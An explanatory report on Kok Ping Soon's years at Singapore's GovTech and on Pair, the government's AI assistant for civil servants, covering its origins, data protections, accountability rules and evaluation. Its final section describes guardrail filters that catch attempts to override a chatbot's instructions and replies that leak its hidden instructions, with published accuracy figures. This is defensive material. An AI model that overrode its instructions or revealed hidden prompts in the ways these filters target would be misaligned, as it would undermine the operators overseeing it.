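# Kok Ping Soon on AI in the Singapore government, and the Pair assistant for civil servants

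## Who is Kok Ping Soon, and how did Pair begin?

Kok Ping Soon is the chief executive of the Singapore Business Federation (SBF), the national business chamber. From May 2018 until 1 June 2023 he ran the Government Technology Agency, or GovTech, which builds and buys digital systems for the Singapore government. Pair is a writing and research assistant for Singapore's roughly 150,000 public officers, or government employees. It gives them a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on terms the government has agreed with the companies supplying the model. A team of five inside GovTech began work on Pair around the turn of 2023, about five months before Kok left the agency.

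### Kok before, during and after GovTech

Kok was a career administrator. He held posts at the Economic Development Board, the Singapore Tourism Board and the Ministry of Trade and Industry, according to *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints new Chief Executive* (2018), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which is now GovTech's parent ministry. He then directed the National Security Co-ordination Centre in the Prime Minister's Office. His last job before GovTech was deputy secretary at the Ministry of Manpower, where he oversaw workplace safety and human capital policy, and some digitalisation work. On 1 May 2018 he took over GovTech from Jacqueline Poh, who had led it since 2016.

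MDDI's *Leadership change in GovTech* (2023), the government's notice of Kok's departure, credits him with the Digital Government Blueprint, a Digital Academy for training officials, a cyber security operations centre, and the COVID-19 contact-tracing systems TraceTogether and SafeEntry. Farewell notices are generous with credit, and much of this was the work of an organisation with thousands of staff. The item that matters for Pair is the Government Commercial Cloud, whose development Kok oversaw. Agencies use it to run their systems on commercial providers' computers, and Pair's builders later put their tool on it.

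The government announced Kok's departure from GovTech on 30 March 2023. Two days later, according to People Matters' *Singapore Business Federation appoints Kok Ping Soon as new CEO*, Kok, then 52, became chief executive-designate of the SBF while staying on at GovTech for two months. On 1 June he left the civil service, and Goh Wei Boon succeeded him. Goh came from the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, an agency that develops technology for national security. Kok still writes as head of the SBF, and The Business Times' page of his columns, *Kok Ping Soon*, has an article from August 2026 on AI and jobs.

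### GovTech, OGP and the people who spoke for Pair

GovTech is a statutory board, a public body under a ministry with its own board and chief executive. The government created it in October 2016 when it broke up an older agency, the Info-communications Development Authority. In 2017 it came under the Prime Minister's Office, as the body that carries out the plans of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (GovTech, 2023). In Kok's last weeks as chief executive, it employed 3,500 people across government. According to Global Government Forum's *Smart fellows*, an interview with Kok from that time, most of its income came from charging ministries and agencies for staff, devices and services, and it also received central funds for new products.

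Pair came from Open Government Products (OGP), a team of software builders under Li Hongyi that became a division of GovTech in July 2019, a little over a year into Kok's tenure. OGP's job is to experiment. According to GovInsider's *An engineer as civil servant*, its teams are sheltered from the usual pressures of the bureaucracy so that they can build prototypes quickly. Abdullah (2025), in *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity*, called OGP an "independent division" of GovTech.

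Every January, all of Open Government Products (OGP) stops its regular work for a month to hold a hackathon, Hack for Public Good. Small teams pick a problem, talk to users and build a working prototype, which they present to officials from across government at a Demo Day. OGP says in *About Hack for Public Good* that about seventy percent of its products started this way. As OGP now describes the process, its own leadership then reviews each prototype by the size of the problem, how fast the team worked during the month and whether real people use the result. It may assign a team to the prototype, fold it into an existing product, release it without support, or shut it down. If the process was the same in 2023, the decision to keep building Pair did not need to start with GovTech's chief executive.

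Kok also did not have to defend it in public, because ministers answer for agencies in Singapore's Parliament. Most of the early statements came from Janil Puthucheary, then Senior Minister of State for Communications and Information and minister in charge of GovTech, and Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, who was also responsible for the Smart Nation programme. Moses Soh, a senior product manager at OGP, presented the tool. Later, He Ruimin, the government's Chief AI Officer, and Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer, also spoke about it. Goh has spoken for GovTech's newer AI tools, for instance in The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*.

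### What a language model does, and why officials could not just use ChatGPT

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how text continues. During training, the developer's software feeds it very large amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of each passage well. To answer a written request, called a prompt, the program picks a likely next word (strictly, often a fragment of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. A chatbot such as ChatGPT has had further training to make its replies useful in conversation. Teo described ChatGPT to Parliament as a combination of language models and "alignment techniques", the usual name for that further training (Teo, 2023, *Leverage on AI to increase accessibility of Government services*).

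The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. *Guidelines on the use of online generative artificial intelligence tools* explains to officials that the reply fits what the model has learned. For common subjects this mostly produces true sentences, because most of what people write about them is true. Errors are more likely where there is little training text. Suppose an officer asks for the income ceiling of a small grant scheme. The model may have come across hundreds of income ceilings but never this one, in which case the likeliest continuation is a plausible figure in a well-formed sentence. A fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources is called a hallucination. The wrong figure reads exactly like a right one, which is why UKAuthority's *Civil servants told to use generative AI with caution*, on the British government's advice to its staff, warns that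 answers can look credible and still mislead. Pasting the scheme's rules into the prompt helps because it gives the model the correct number, but the model can still misreport the rules or add something they do not contain.

In the week that OGP first showed Pair, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a wrong answer, and the market value of Google's parent company fell sharply.

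Pasting in the rules leads to the second problem, which is that a public chatbot runs on its owner's computers. When an officer pastes in a draft policy paper and asks for a summary, the whole draft goes to a private company, quite possibly in another country. The company may keep a copy in its logs, or use the text to train later models, which could then repeat pieces of it to strangers. Even if neither happens, the officer has already disclosed the document to an outsider, and the government can't get it back. Singapore's later contracts with suppliers suggest that officials worried about both risks. MDDI's *MCI response to PQ on Regulations on Input Prompts* (2024) mentions clauses against keeping data and limits on using it to train other models. Someone who signs up for a free chatbot gets no such negotiated terms.

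A document can be unsafe to paste into an AI tool even if it has no secrecy marking. The British rule, in the Cabinet Office's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, also covers anything that "reveals the intent of government" where that intent may not be public. Much ordinary drafting falls under this, including the questions an official might ask while working out a policy. Outsiders also could not inspect the products. *ChatGPT in the Public Sector*, a research paper from April 2023, noted that the companies were releasing less and less detail about their models, which made it harder for public employers to judge what they would be adopting.

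### From a Word plugin to a trial

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Puthucheary (2023), in *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)*, says work on Pair began about a month later, which fits the start of OGP's January hackathon. *Pairing with AI for Public Sector Impact in Singapore* (United Nations Development Programme [UNDP], 2024) names the five builders as Moses Soh, Carina Lim, Sheikh Salim, Talitha Chin and Pallani Kumaran. It presents Pair as a product of OGP's bottom-up way of working, in contrast to product strategy dictated by senior leaders. UNDP was writing in praise of the project, but the dates support its account, since a month is very little time for an instruction to come down through a government.

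He Ruimin later described the idea in ETHOS's *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), an interview in a Singapore public service journal. Some technologists at OGP wanted to put a "wrapper" around ChatGPT, meaning government software that sends an officer's text to an outside company's model and returns the answer. They knew that security rules ruled out simply using the public website, and Microsoft and OpenAI helped them find another way. The team's project page, Open Government Products' *Pair* (2023), dated 30 January, lists data security and "a lack of government context" as obstacles. A model trained largely on text from the open internet has little information about an agency's internal practice or its earlier replies to citizens.

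The first version of Pair was a plugin for Microsoft Word. OGP showed it at Demo Day on 9 February 2023, where its teams presented more than thirty prototypes (Open Government Products, *Hack for Public Good 2023 Projects*, 2023). *Cities explore the potential of ChatGPT* (Wray, 2023) reported Soh's presentation. Soh argued that officials spend much of their day writing and also think by writing, so a tool that speeds up writing would speed up the rest of their work. He had put Pair inside Microsoft Office because public officers spend most of their time there. Pair could help research and draft policy papers, summarise news, and summarise a long document in seconds. It could also check a reply to a resident against the agency's earlier replies, and remove personal details from contracts. The model came through Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells organisations access to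 OpenAI's models, though Soh said the team would add other suppliers.

A product manager made these claims while showing a prototype about six weeks old, so they are best read as a list of intended uses. Soh's team was already planning a pilot with up to 150,000 officers. GovInsider's *ChatGPT and the public service*, a commentary from later that spring, puts the number at 90,000 civil servants. The two numbers may count different groups, since Singapore's civil service, strictly defined, excludes statutory boards such as GovTech.

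After the hackathon, the team turned the plugin into a separate chat window, Pair Chat (Open Government Products, *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good*), which is the form most officers came to know. Interest in the technology extended beyond Pair. In a poll four months after ChatGPT's release, more than 20 agencies proposed over 40 uses for it, according to Civil Service College's *Generating Momentum for AI Adoption in the Public Service*. At the start of May, the Ministry of Communications and Information e-mailed every civil servant its rules for using such tools (The Straits Times, *Public officers allowed to use ChatGPT and other AI*, 2023).

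The timeline below sets these events beside Kok's last months at GovTech.

| Date | Pair and language models in government | Kok and GovTech |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Kok is in his fifth year as chief executive |
| About the end of December 2022 | OGP starts work on Pair | |
| 30 January 2023 | OGP publishes its project page for Pair | |
| 7 February | Teo tells Parliament that the government is studying tools like ChatGPT | |
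| 9 February | OGP shows Pair at Demo Day | |
| 28 February | Puthucheary tells Parliament that Pair is still in development and that a pilot will follow | |
| 30 March | | The government announces that Kok will leave and Goh will succeed him |
| About the end of March | Agencies report over 40 possible uses of ChatGPT | |
| 1 April | | Kok becomes chief executive-designate of the SBF and keeps his GovTech post |
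| April to June, exact days unpublished | OGP builds Pair Chat, tests it with 7 agencies, then opens a trial for 5,000 officers | |
| Start of May | The ministry e-mails its rules on AI tools to civil servants | |
| 1 June | | Goh takes over GovTech; Kok becomes chief executive of the SBF |

It is unclear which of the April to June milestones fell in Kok's time, because Open Government Products dates them only by quarter and he left two-thirds of the way through this one. On 18 July Puthucheary put Pair's registered users at about 4,000, while Open Government Products' *Pair* claims more than 11,000 users within two months of the trial's launch. If both counts are right and Puthucheary's was up to date, the larger trial was less than two months old on 18 July, so it opened around 18 May at the earliest, either in Kok's last two weeks or under Goh. The small test with seven agencies came first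 and more probably fell in Kok's time.

So Kok headed GovTech while Pair was a hackathon prototype and, at most, an early trial. The commercial cloud it ran on took shape during his tenure, and OGP became a GovTech division under him, though he did not necessarily make either decision. OGP, UNDP and He do not mention him in their accounts of Pair's origin. Andrea Phua, a senior official in the government's National AI Group, told ETHOS that leaders' support for experimentation was "paramount", but did not name anyone.

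In mid-July 2023, Puthucheary still spoke of early adopters and hoped to offer Pair to all agencies soon. OGP opened it to all public officers sometime between July and September. According to a later MDDI count, about 80% of the 150,000 officers had used it. Goh was chief executive throughout this expansion, and GovTech's *Our team* page still listed him in that post in October 2026.

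## What has Kok said about AI and innovation in government?

Between February 2023, when OGP first showed Pair, and his last day at GovTech, Kok sat on a conference panel in London, gave a long interview and addressed technology suppliers in Singapore. Each time he talked about digital projects in general: how leaders should treat them, how to pay for them and what to buy ready-made. Most of his comments on AI date from 2026, when he headed the SBF, and are about companies.

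### The last months at GovTech

The London event was Global Government Forum's innovation conference, held at Central Hall Westminster on 21 March (Hunt, 2023, *Innovation 2023 as it happened*). Kok shared a panel with two British officials, Sapana Agrawal of the Cabinet Office and Gina Gill of the Ministry of Justice. Automated Intelligence (2023), a company that exhibited at the conference, reported that Kok named "three broad ingredients" of an innovative organisation: leadership, process and resources. He asked whether leaders set an agenda, keep an open culture and take risks, and asked "what's their reaction to failure?" Process meant discipline and design thinking, in which a team studies what users need and tries out rough versions early. Resources included time for people to innovate.

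This is fairly standard conference advice. The point about failure probably mattered most to that audience, since few people raised a hand when asked whether they felt confident enough to take a risk and fail.

Kok was much more specific in the Global Government Forum interview, where he explained how GovTech funded projects. Staff could spend up to S$250,000 (then about £150,000) on experimental development over six months without normal procurement. If the results looked promising, the project manager could spend up to S$2 million with pre-approved suppliers, again without a full tender. For large projects, GovTech had worked out staged funding with the Ministry of Finance. Finance managers approved the idea in principle, then released money one "sprint" (a short stretch of development) at a time. Before each sprint, the team had to show that the problem was worth solving and that its method,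 measures of success and cost estimates were sound. "Scrutiny is not based on the specifications of the system," Kok said, because nobody had yet decided what to build.

These rules limit the loss from a bad idea to S$250,000 and half a year, and they let a big project stop after any sprint. They help less with a tool whose main risk isn't financial, since a chatbot prototype can cost very little and still leak a document in its first week. Kok did not say whether Pair had used either allowance.

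He also wanted senior officials to understand the technology. Permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in Singapore's ministries, took a course on digital transformation that GovTech had developed with Harvard's Kennedy School. Kok wanted them to "know enough to be dangerous", by which he meant able to ask the right questions and steer a team without needing to be programmers. He said Singapore did not yet have such leadership.

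Kok's advice on shared tools was "Be careful what you mandate!" He said agencies should adopt GovTech's products because they are "better, faster, cheaper" than what the agencies already have. But he made an exception for Singpass, the national digital identity system, and credited much of its success to a rule that stopped agencies from running their own log-ins. He did not discuss compulsory chatbots, but his general warning seems a better guide to his likely view of them than the Singpass exception, because a drafting assistant gains much less than an identity system from everyone using it.

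The industry briefing took place on 24 May, a week before Kok left. GovTech's *Government projected to spend more than $3 billion on ICT in FY23* (2023), the official release, puts planned technology spending for the year at S$3.3 billion, down from S$3.8 billion in each of the two years before. GovTech said that joint purchasing and the move to the cloud had saved money. Kok's statement in the release covers the cloud, building systems jointly with industry, and contracts for small firms, but does not mention AI.

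Kok also argued in the speech for buying ready-made software by subscription, according to GovInsider's report of the briefing, *Singapore's digital government to prioritise industry collaborations, sustainable procurement* (Hirdaramani, 2023). He said officials had to "break the mindset that the government is very unique" when many of its functions are the same as anyone else's. He also said that moving systems to the cloud had cut their cost by 30 to 40% on average and made development 3 to 14 times faster. Hirdaramani reports no method for either figure, and the range for development speed is too wide to indicate much about a typical project. Pair only partly fits Kok's argument for ready-made software, because it is a government wrapper around a bought-in model.

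Hirdaramani credits the mention of Pair at the briefing to Kevin Ng, a senior director at GovTech, and Thao Dang of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, rather than Kok. They presented it as an upcoming tool that could help developers work quickly. The remark could easily be mistaken for Kok's because his name is in the headline. In the report's other mention of AI, Kok's deputy, Henry Chang, raised AI's carbon footprint.

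The sources consulted contain no statement by Kok on ChatGPT or Pair from the panel, the briefing or his own posts. He may have said more in London than an exhibitor wrote down. Global Government Forum offered a recording of the panel, but Hunt's page has no transcript. By then, the member of parliament Yip Hon Weng had already asked the government, on 28 February, how it would "ensure and validate the accuracy" of reports and speeches that officials wrote with ChatGPT. Puthucheary (2023) answered for the Prime Minister in *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT to write reports and speeches*.

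### From GovTech to small firms

In *Business not as usual*, an interview by Kwan Wei Kevin Tan published by The Edge Singapore in about March 2026, Kok said that during his time at GovTech, the agency could deliver wonderful projects and still find that adoption, "even within government agencies, is quite slow because organisational change is difficult". His remedy was to train people together. He said that sending IT staff on one course and operations staff on another does not work, and that the most senior officials have to attend too. GovTech therefore included permanent secretaries and their deputies in its courses. The SBF is now trying this approach with mixed teams from small firms, in partnership with the National University of Singapore's Institute of Systems Science.

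He had described much the same practice in 2023, so this is a settled view, which he had five years to form. He gave no figures and did not name a project that was slow. He left before Pair reached most officers, so his remark is not evidence about how fast Pair spread.

The rest of what Kok has said about adopting AI concerns business. Only 14.5% of Singapore's small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, against 62.5% of larger ones, according to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Kok gave Tan four reasons for the gap:

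- **Data.** Most small firms keep records that are messy or scattered across systems that do not connect, and AI cannot work reliably across a company on that basis.
- **Integration.** An employee using a chatbot alone mainly needs to write good prompts. A company-wide system has to work with the software that holds the firm's accounts, stock and customer records.
- **Skills.** A keen employee can run a pilot, but spreading the tool through the company competes with the daily work.
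- **Risk and governance.** Large companies can pay for data security, legal compliance and clear accountability, and small ones often cannot.

Kok said the list came from the Singapore Business Federation's surveys and from what its members report. The survey evidence only partly supports it. In the federation's 2025 digitalisation survey, published as *AI, Data Analytics and IoT Set to Shape the Next Phase*, 49% of businesses named the high cost of implementation as a challenge in adopting AI, 48% named lack of knowledge and expertise, and 43% named data privacy and security. The last two match Kok's points on skills and risk. Cost, which ranked alongside skills at the top, is not among his four, and he told Tan that the government "has already lowered the cost of adoption". There is some support for that claim, as the share of firms naming cost as an obstacle to digital technology in general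 fell from 73% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, though it was still the most common complaint.

He had taken cost more seriously a few weeks earlier. In *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore*, Lam and Kok (2026) describe a tanker operator with about 30 employees that tried AI tools and gave them up. The recurring bills for licences and tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge, soon outweighed the benefits the firm could see, and staff were not confident enough to build the tools into their daily work. The finance director of a 50-person shipping agency knew that AI could help with a growing pile of invoices, but had no time to test anything and found the grant application tedious. The article proposes an AI supplement to an existing government grant to reduce the upfront cost. It also calls for more advisory support, though Marcus Lam may have an interest in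 this because he is executive chairman of PwC Singapore, which sells advice.

The two positions on cost may be compatible, since a grant helps a firm start and the tanker operator's problem was ongoing costs.

The article's most useful idea is its distinction between individual and enterprise productivity. Many employees of small firms already use off-the-shelf AI tools, outside the company's own systems, to draft e-mails or analyse spreadsheets. They work faster, but the firm loses that gain when they leave. Lam and Kok argue that to keep it, the firm has to make AI part of invoicing, procurement and other core functions. Kok has not applied the distinction to Pair himself, but the same could happen in a ministry, where an officer may draft faster with Pair while the agency's procedures stay the same.

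### Kok's reading of the MIT study

In his interview with The Edge Singapore, Kok also commented on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which reported that 95% of organisations saw no return from generative AI. He summed up the result as "very high adoption, but very low transformation". He said the technology works, and that the failures come from weak data foundations, pilots unconnected to real workflows, and organisations that change too slowly.

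His summary is close to a section heading in *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). The study draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all carried out between January and June 2025. It is dated July and became famous in August, when Fortune (2025) reported it with different numbers (150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees). Investors then took it as a judgement on AI as a whole, but Fortune (2025) pointed out three days later that this was not exactly what the research had found.

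The 95% figure comes from comparing two kinds of tool. The table shows the share of organisations that reached each stage, according to Challapally and colleagues.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 40% that never looked into a task-specific tool and another 40% that looked into one but did not run a pilot. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20). These figures therefore give a pilot failure rate of 75%, not the 95% popularly claimed. The researchers are partly to blame for the confusion, because they also wrote in their summary that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" bring in millions.

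"Successfully implemented" is also a loose measure. For the task-specific tools, it meant that users or executives had said the tool had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Nobody checked company accounts, and Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" and warn that organisations may define success differently. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them, which is very weak evidence for a claim that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return".

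General-purpose chatbots did far better, with about four in five pilots leading to use, but the study seems to have held them to an easier test by counting deployment alone. Pair Chat is a general-purpose chatbot, so the 95% figure is no basis for criticising it or for praising it for beating the odds.

In the study, "transformation" also means change across a whole industry, while Kok used the word for change inside an organisation. The researchers scored industries on signs such as shifts in market share, the growth of new AI companies and new business models, and found little structural change in seven out of nine. Ministries don't compete for market share, so this part of the study has no obvious equivalent in government.

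Kok's account of the causes holds up less well than his summary. Challapally and colleagues agree with him that tools fail when they fit badly into daily work. But they say the core barrier is that tools do not retain feedback, adapt to context or improve with use, "not infrastructure, regulation, or talent", and they list data and risk among the things that people wrongly blame. Failure to learn is a fault in the product, so it is hard to agree with Kok that the technology works. When they asked participants to rate common barriers, concern about the quality of model output came second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. Difficult change management was also on the list, so Kok's point about organisations has some support. However, they conclude that tools able to learn can deliver value "even without major organizational restructuring".

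Kok may well be right that small firms in Singapore struggle with data and skills, but this study doesn't support that diagnosis. Fortune explains that the researchers' project, NANDA, develops protocols for networks of AI agents, so they have a professional interest of their own in more adaptive systems.

### Junior work and "cognitive surrender"

By August 2026, Kok's main worry about AI had become the training of young professionals. He had already told The Edge Singapore about a "possible break in the career ladder", because AI now does in minutes much of the research, slides and number-crunching that new lawyers, accountants and consultants used to spend their first years on. Bosses expect quick results, and the graduates may never learn how the work is done.

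Kok (2026), in *AI will affect jobs unevenly. Singapore’s response must be just as targeted*, separates "cognitive AI", meaning language models and software agents that draft, code and analyse, from "embodied AI" in robots and vehicles. He welcomes embodied AI because factories, ports and building sites are short of workers. He worries about cognitive AI because it first takes over the tasks that teach juniors context, pattern recognition and judgment. A firm that automates these tasks saves money now but may run short of experienced people later. He does not want to slow adoption, but asks employers, schools and the government to redesign junior jobs and to expand apprenticeships and supervised projects.

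The evidence that this is already happening is weak, and Kok's interpretation of it has changed. The share of graduates in full-time permanent work within six months fell from 87.5% in 2022 to 74.4% in 2025. In the interview, he attributed slower hiring to the economy and geopolitical uncertainty rather than AI. About five months later, he wrote that AI was "not the only reason" but that there was a correlation, because generative AI was becoming common just as entry-level hiring weakened. Many other things changed over those three years. He also cites a Ministry of Trade and Industry study that linked early AI adoption to higher revenue and higher total employment in firms. The first job gains went mainly to higher earners and mid-career workers, which fits his theory that AI helps people who already have experience. But the gains spread across age and wage groups as firms got further with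 AI, which is more encouraging for the young than his theory suggests.

Kok came closest to addressing hallucination at a Business Times roundtable the day after the commentary appeared. *Bringing tech and people together for Singapore's AI future* (Elysia Tan, 2026) contains edited excerpts from the discussion. Kok said AI is so easy to use that workers can fall into "cognitive surrender": "the answers generally look so pretty and correct, you just run with it". He wanted employers to make sure junior staff still go through a learning process and "learn how to challenge AI". He was talking about workers in general and named no product.

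The remark connects his two concerns, because checking a fluent answer takes judgment, and in his view people get that judgment from the routine work that AI is taking away. An office could therefore require staff to check everything the chatbot writes, and after some years have fewer people able to do it. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong raised the same worry about lost learning that October, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026).

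Kok spoke of firms and their profits, but the early work he recalled at the roundtable, preparing slides and reading through piles of documents, was in the civil service. Soh pitched Pair for much the same work, so the worry applies at least as well to young public officers as to young accountants.

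## How does Pair work, and what guards against leaks, errors and misuse?

Pair Chat looks much like ChatGPT, but it routes officers' text differently. The government has also set rules on what officers may enter and who is responsible for the output.

### From the officer's laptop to the model and back

Suppose an officer has to answer a resident's complaint about a rejected grant application. The officer opens Pair Chat on a government laptop, pastes in the complaint and the scheme's rules, and asks for a draft reply. Pair's own servers on the Government Commercial Cloud pass the request to the outside company's model and return the draft for the officer to check before using it. GovTech's *Terms of Use* (2023), which bind every Pair user, set out this arrangement.

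GovTech can swap the model behind Pair Chat without rebuilding the product. Pair Chat first connected to OpenAI's models, through Azure, and to Google's PaLM. GovTech's terms from April 2023 list GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. According to Open Government Products, the team moved between July and September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could take in longer documents and had more recent knowledge. In 2026, GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* described Pair Chat as built on Claude Sonnet 4, though the model may have changed since.

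GovTech warned users in 2023 that the models had no access to the internet. In its 2026 report card, Open Government Products lists new connections to web search, to agencies' files on SharePoint (Microsoft's system for shared documents), and to parliamentary debates, Supreme Court judgments and legislation. An officer can now look up the text of an Act instead of relying on what the model learned in training. The SharePoint connection may weaken a safeguard, though, because the software picks the files, whereas an officer chooses which documents to paste in. Much then depends on whether someone labelled and stored the files correctly.

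Officers whose computers are cut off from the internet can use Pair Intern, which works by e-mail. They send the assistant a file and get the analysis back in a reply.

AIBots, a separate GovTech platform, suits recurring questions. An officer uploads a document such as the agency's travel policy, writes instructions about tone and limits, and shares the resulting chatbot with colleagues. When someone asks about hotel allowances, the software uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it searches the uploaded documents for the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them. According to GovTech's *AIBots*, building a bot takes less than 15 minutes, and only people on the government network can reach it. Errors in a shared bot reach everyone who relies on it. If nobody replaces the travel policy when it changes, for example,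 every colleague who asks gets the old allowance. Pair has a similar feature called Assistants.

### Who else can read the text

In February 2023, Puthucheary told Parliament that the government had an agreement with Azure OpenAI to keep government information confidential. Under GovTech's terms, Azure OpenAI did not store requests or replies, even to check for abuse, and Microsoft did not train its own models on them. The models ran in the United States, which GovTech justified by pointing out that no data was stored there.

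The promise covers only the supplier. GovTech may log officers' messages, and agencies can ask for reports on how their staff use Pair. That is probably a sensible trade-off, because someone should be able to check past use for misuse, and a supplier that keeps no records can't do that.

GovTech has published less about the arrangements for Claude. In 2023 it promised to use only models with data security at least as good as Azure's. Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI* still advertises "no logging by LLM providers", and GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) makes the same claim about outside cloud companies. GovInsider goes further, saying the data "stays within government systems". That was not true of the Azure version, which sent the text to America for processing, and GovInsider does not explain how the data could stay there when the model belongs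 to Anthropic.

Officers may use Pair for material up to RESTRICTED / SENSITIVE NORMAL. The label combines two scales, one for how secret a document is and one for how much harm its release could do to the people or firms in it. Officers must keep material rated higher on either scale out of Pair. Open Government Products describes tools like the public ChatGPT as limited to public data, so Pair's approval for more sensitive material let officers use AI for a good deal of ordinary office work.

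Outsiders cannot fully check the standards behind that approval. IM8, the main rulebook for government IT systems, "is not fully published", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). GovTech has revised IM8 so that the required controls depend on how risky a system is, according to a speech by Goh Wei Boon that Thian reported in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*.

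### What Parliament asked about foreign models

In January 2024, Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament from the Workers' Party, asked how the government kept confidential data out of prompts to models owned by private or foreign companies. He also asked whether it had signed non-disclosure agreements, with whom, and how it monitored compliance. Giam says in *Preventing disclosure of confidential data through ChatGPT* that he asked because of reports that Samsung engineers had leaked source code to ChatGPT. Another member, Tan Wu Meng, asked whether the government would build its own AI so that prompts need not go to private firms or to computers under foreign jurisdiction.

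Teo (2024) answered both in writing in *Regulations on Input Prompts for Large Language Models*. Highly sensitive systems and data stay off the internet. For sensitive data, officials may adapt open-source models, whose files anyone can download, but must run them on government machines. Commercial companies may own and manage the models used for less sensitive work. Their contracts forbid them to keep the data and limit its use in training. Teo added that the government had technical measures to screen sensitive data, visual reminders for users and "governance measures to enforce compliance".

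Giam notes that Teo did not name the companies, but Puthucheary had named Azure OpenAI in the same Parliament a year earlier. The more serious omission concerns Giam's last question, because Teo did not say how the government would find out if a company kept data it had promised to delete. She mentioned enforcement straight after the reminders to users, so she may have meant that the government checks its own officers.

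She also did not say where the computers were. According to GovTech's terms, Pair's models were in the United States, which was the situation Tan Wu Meng was worried about. A foreign court can demand less from a company that stores nothing, so the contract terms help, but only if the company keeps to them.

The word "sensitive" also causes some confusion. Teo told Parliament that models for sensitive data must run on government servers, yet Pair accepts data marked SENSITIVE NORMAL and passes it to a commercial model. Presumably she meant data above that level, but a member of parliament reading her answer without the classification rules would not have known that.

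None of these agreements would have prevented the Samsung leak, in which staff pasted company material into a public chatbot. A rule against doing so, together with an equally convenient approved tool, is better protection.

### The officer answers for the text

When Yip Hon Weng asked about accuracy in February 2023, Puthucheary replied that Pair was meant to assist civil servants, who would still make the policy decisions. They were "directly responsible" for making sure documents were relevant, accurate and appropriate, and would still write highly confidential material entirely themselves.

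Under the May 2023 guidelines, officers must not give sensitive information to applications such as ChatGPT and must vet all AI-generated work for accuracy and copyright, The Straits Times reported. Developers should also test government applications for accuracy and robustness. Under Pair's terms, GovTech "is NOT responsible" for the accuracy or quality of Pair's output, and officers may not use that output unchecked or for personal matters. Officers who breach the terms repeatedly or seriously can lose their accounts.

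The government took more care with chatbots that answer the public directly. In her 9 May 2023 reply, *Leverage new AI technologies in Government services*, Teo (2023) said their responses had to be accurate and reliable before officials could upgrade them with the new technology, and that this would take a period of testing. France's experience offers some support for her caution. GovInsider reported that the French state digital agency tried out a chatbot, Albert, in public service centres while its answers were still unreliable. The French government later decided not to extend it in that form.

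A resident will read a letter that an officer drafts with Pair and may act on it, so the letter falls somewhere between an internal note and a public chatbot. When Valerie Lee, a member of parliament, asked about such replies, MDDI (2026) answered on 7 May 2026 that AI tools undergo "safety and accuracy testing" before officers get them, and that officers remain responsible for the replies they draft. The assurance about testing goes further than GovTech did in 2023, when it disclaimed accuracy altogether, but the ministry gave no results. In late 2024, OGP built a test suite, Pair Rome, to measure the quality of answers to Singapore officials' requests, but its announcement contains no scores either.

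### What Sentinel and Litmus check

GovTech has published much more about two tools for people who build AI applications. Sentinel is a set of filters that screen what users type and what the model replies while an application is running. Litmus tests an application before launch. GovTech doesn't say in its descriptions of these tools whether Pair uses either one, though its PlatformAI service gives agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel built in.

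The table shows the filters in an early test version of Sentinel, as listed by GovTech, with results from the researchers who built two of them.

| Filter | What it looks for | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard (version 2) | Hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful text | F1 score of 88.1 for Singlish, 87.8 for Chinese, 78.4 for Malay and 66.6 for Tamil |
| Off-Topic | Requests outside a chatbot's stated purpose | 99% precision and recall on artificial examples; 74% recall on harmful prompts from Singapore |
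| PromptGuard | Attempts to override a chatbot's instructions | |
| Cloak | Personal details | |
| System-Prompt-Leakage (then still to come) | Replies that reveal a chatbot's hidden instructions | |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are bad, and recall is the share of bad texts that the filter catches. The F1 score combines the two and is lower than their average when they differ, so a filter with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64, not 70. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *LionGuard 2* that their filter did better on Singlish, Chinese and Malay than the commercial products they tried, often by a wide margin. On Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, Google's filter did better, with a score of 73.4. Even the safety filter relies on an outside company, because an OpenAI model must turn each text into numbers before LionGuard 2 can judge it.

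The Off-Topic filter's score depends heavily on the test. For *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), Chua, Chan and Khoo had GPT-4o write over two million pairs of chatbot instructions and user requests, then trained and tested the filter on a small part of them. The version in the table was almost perfect on these artificial requests but missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts from Singapore. A second version caught 86% of those prompts. The researchers warn that the method suits chatbots with a narrow job. It could help an AIBot for travel claims, but is a poor fit for Pair Chat, where nearly any work request is on topic.

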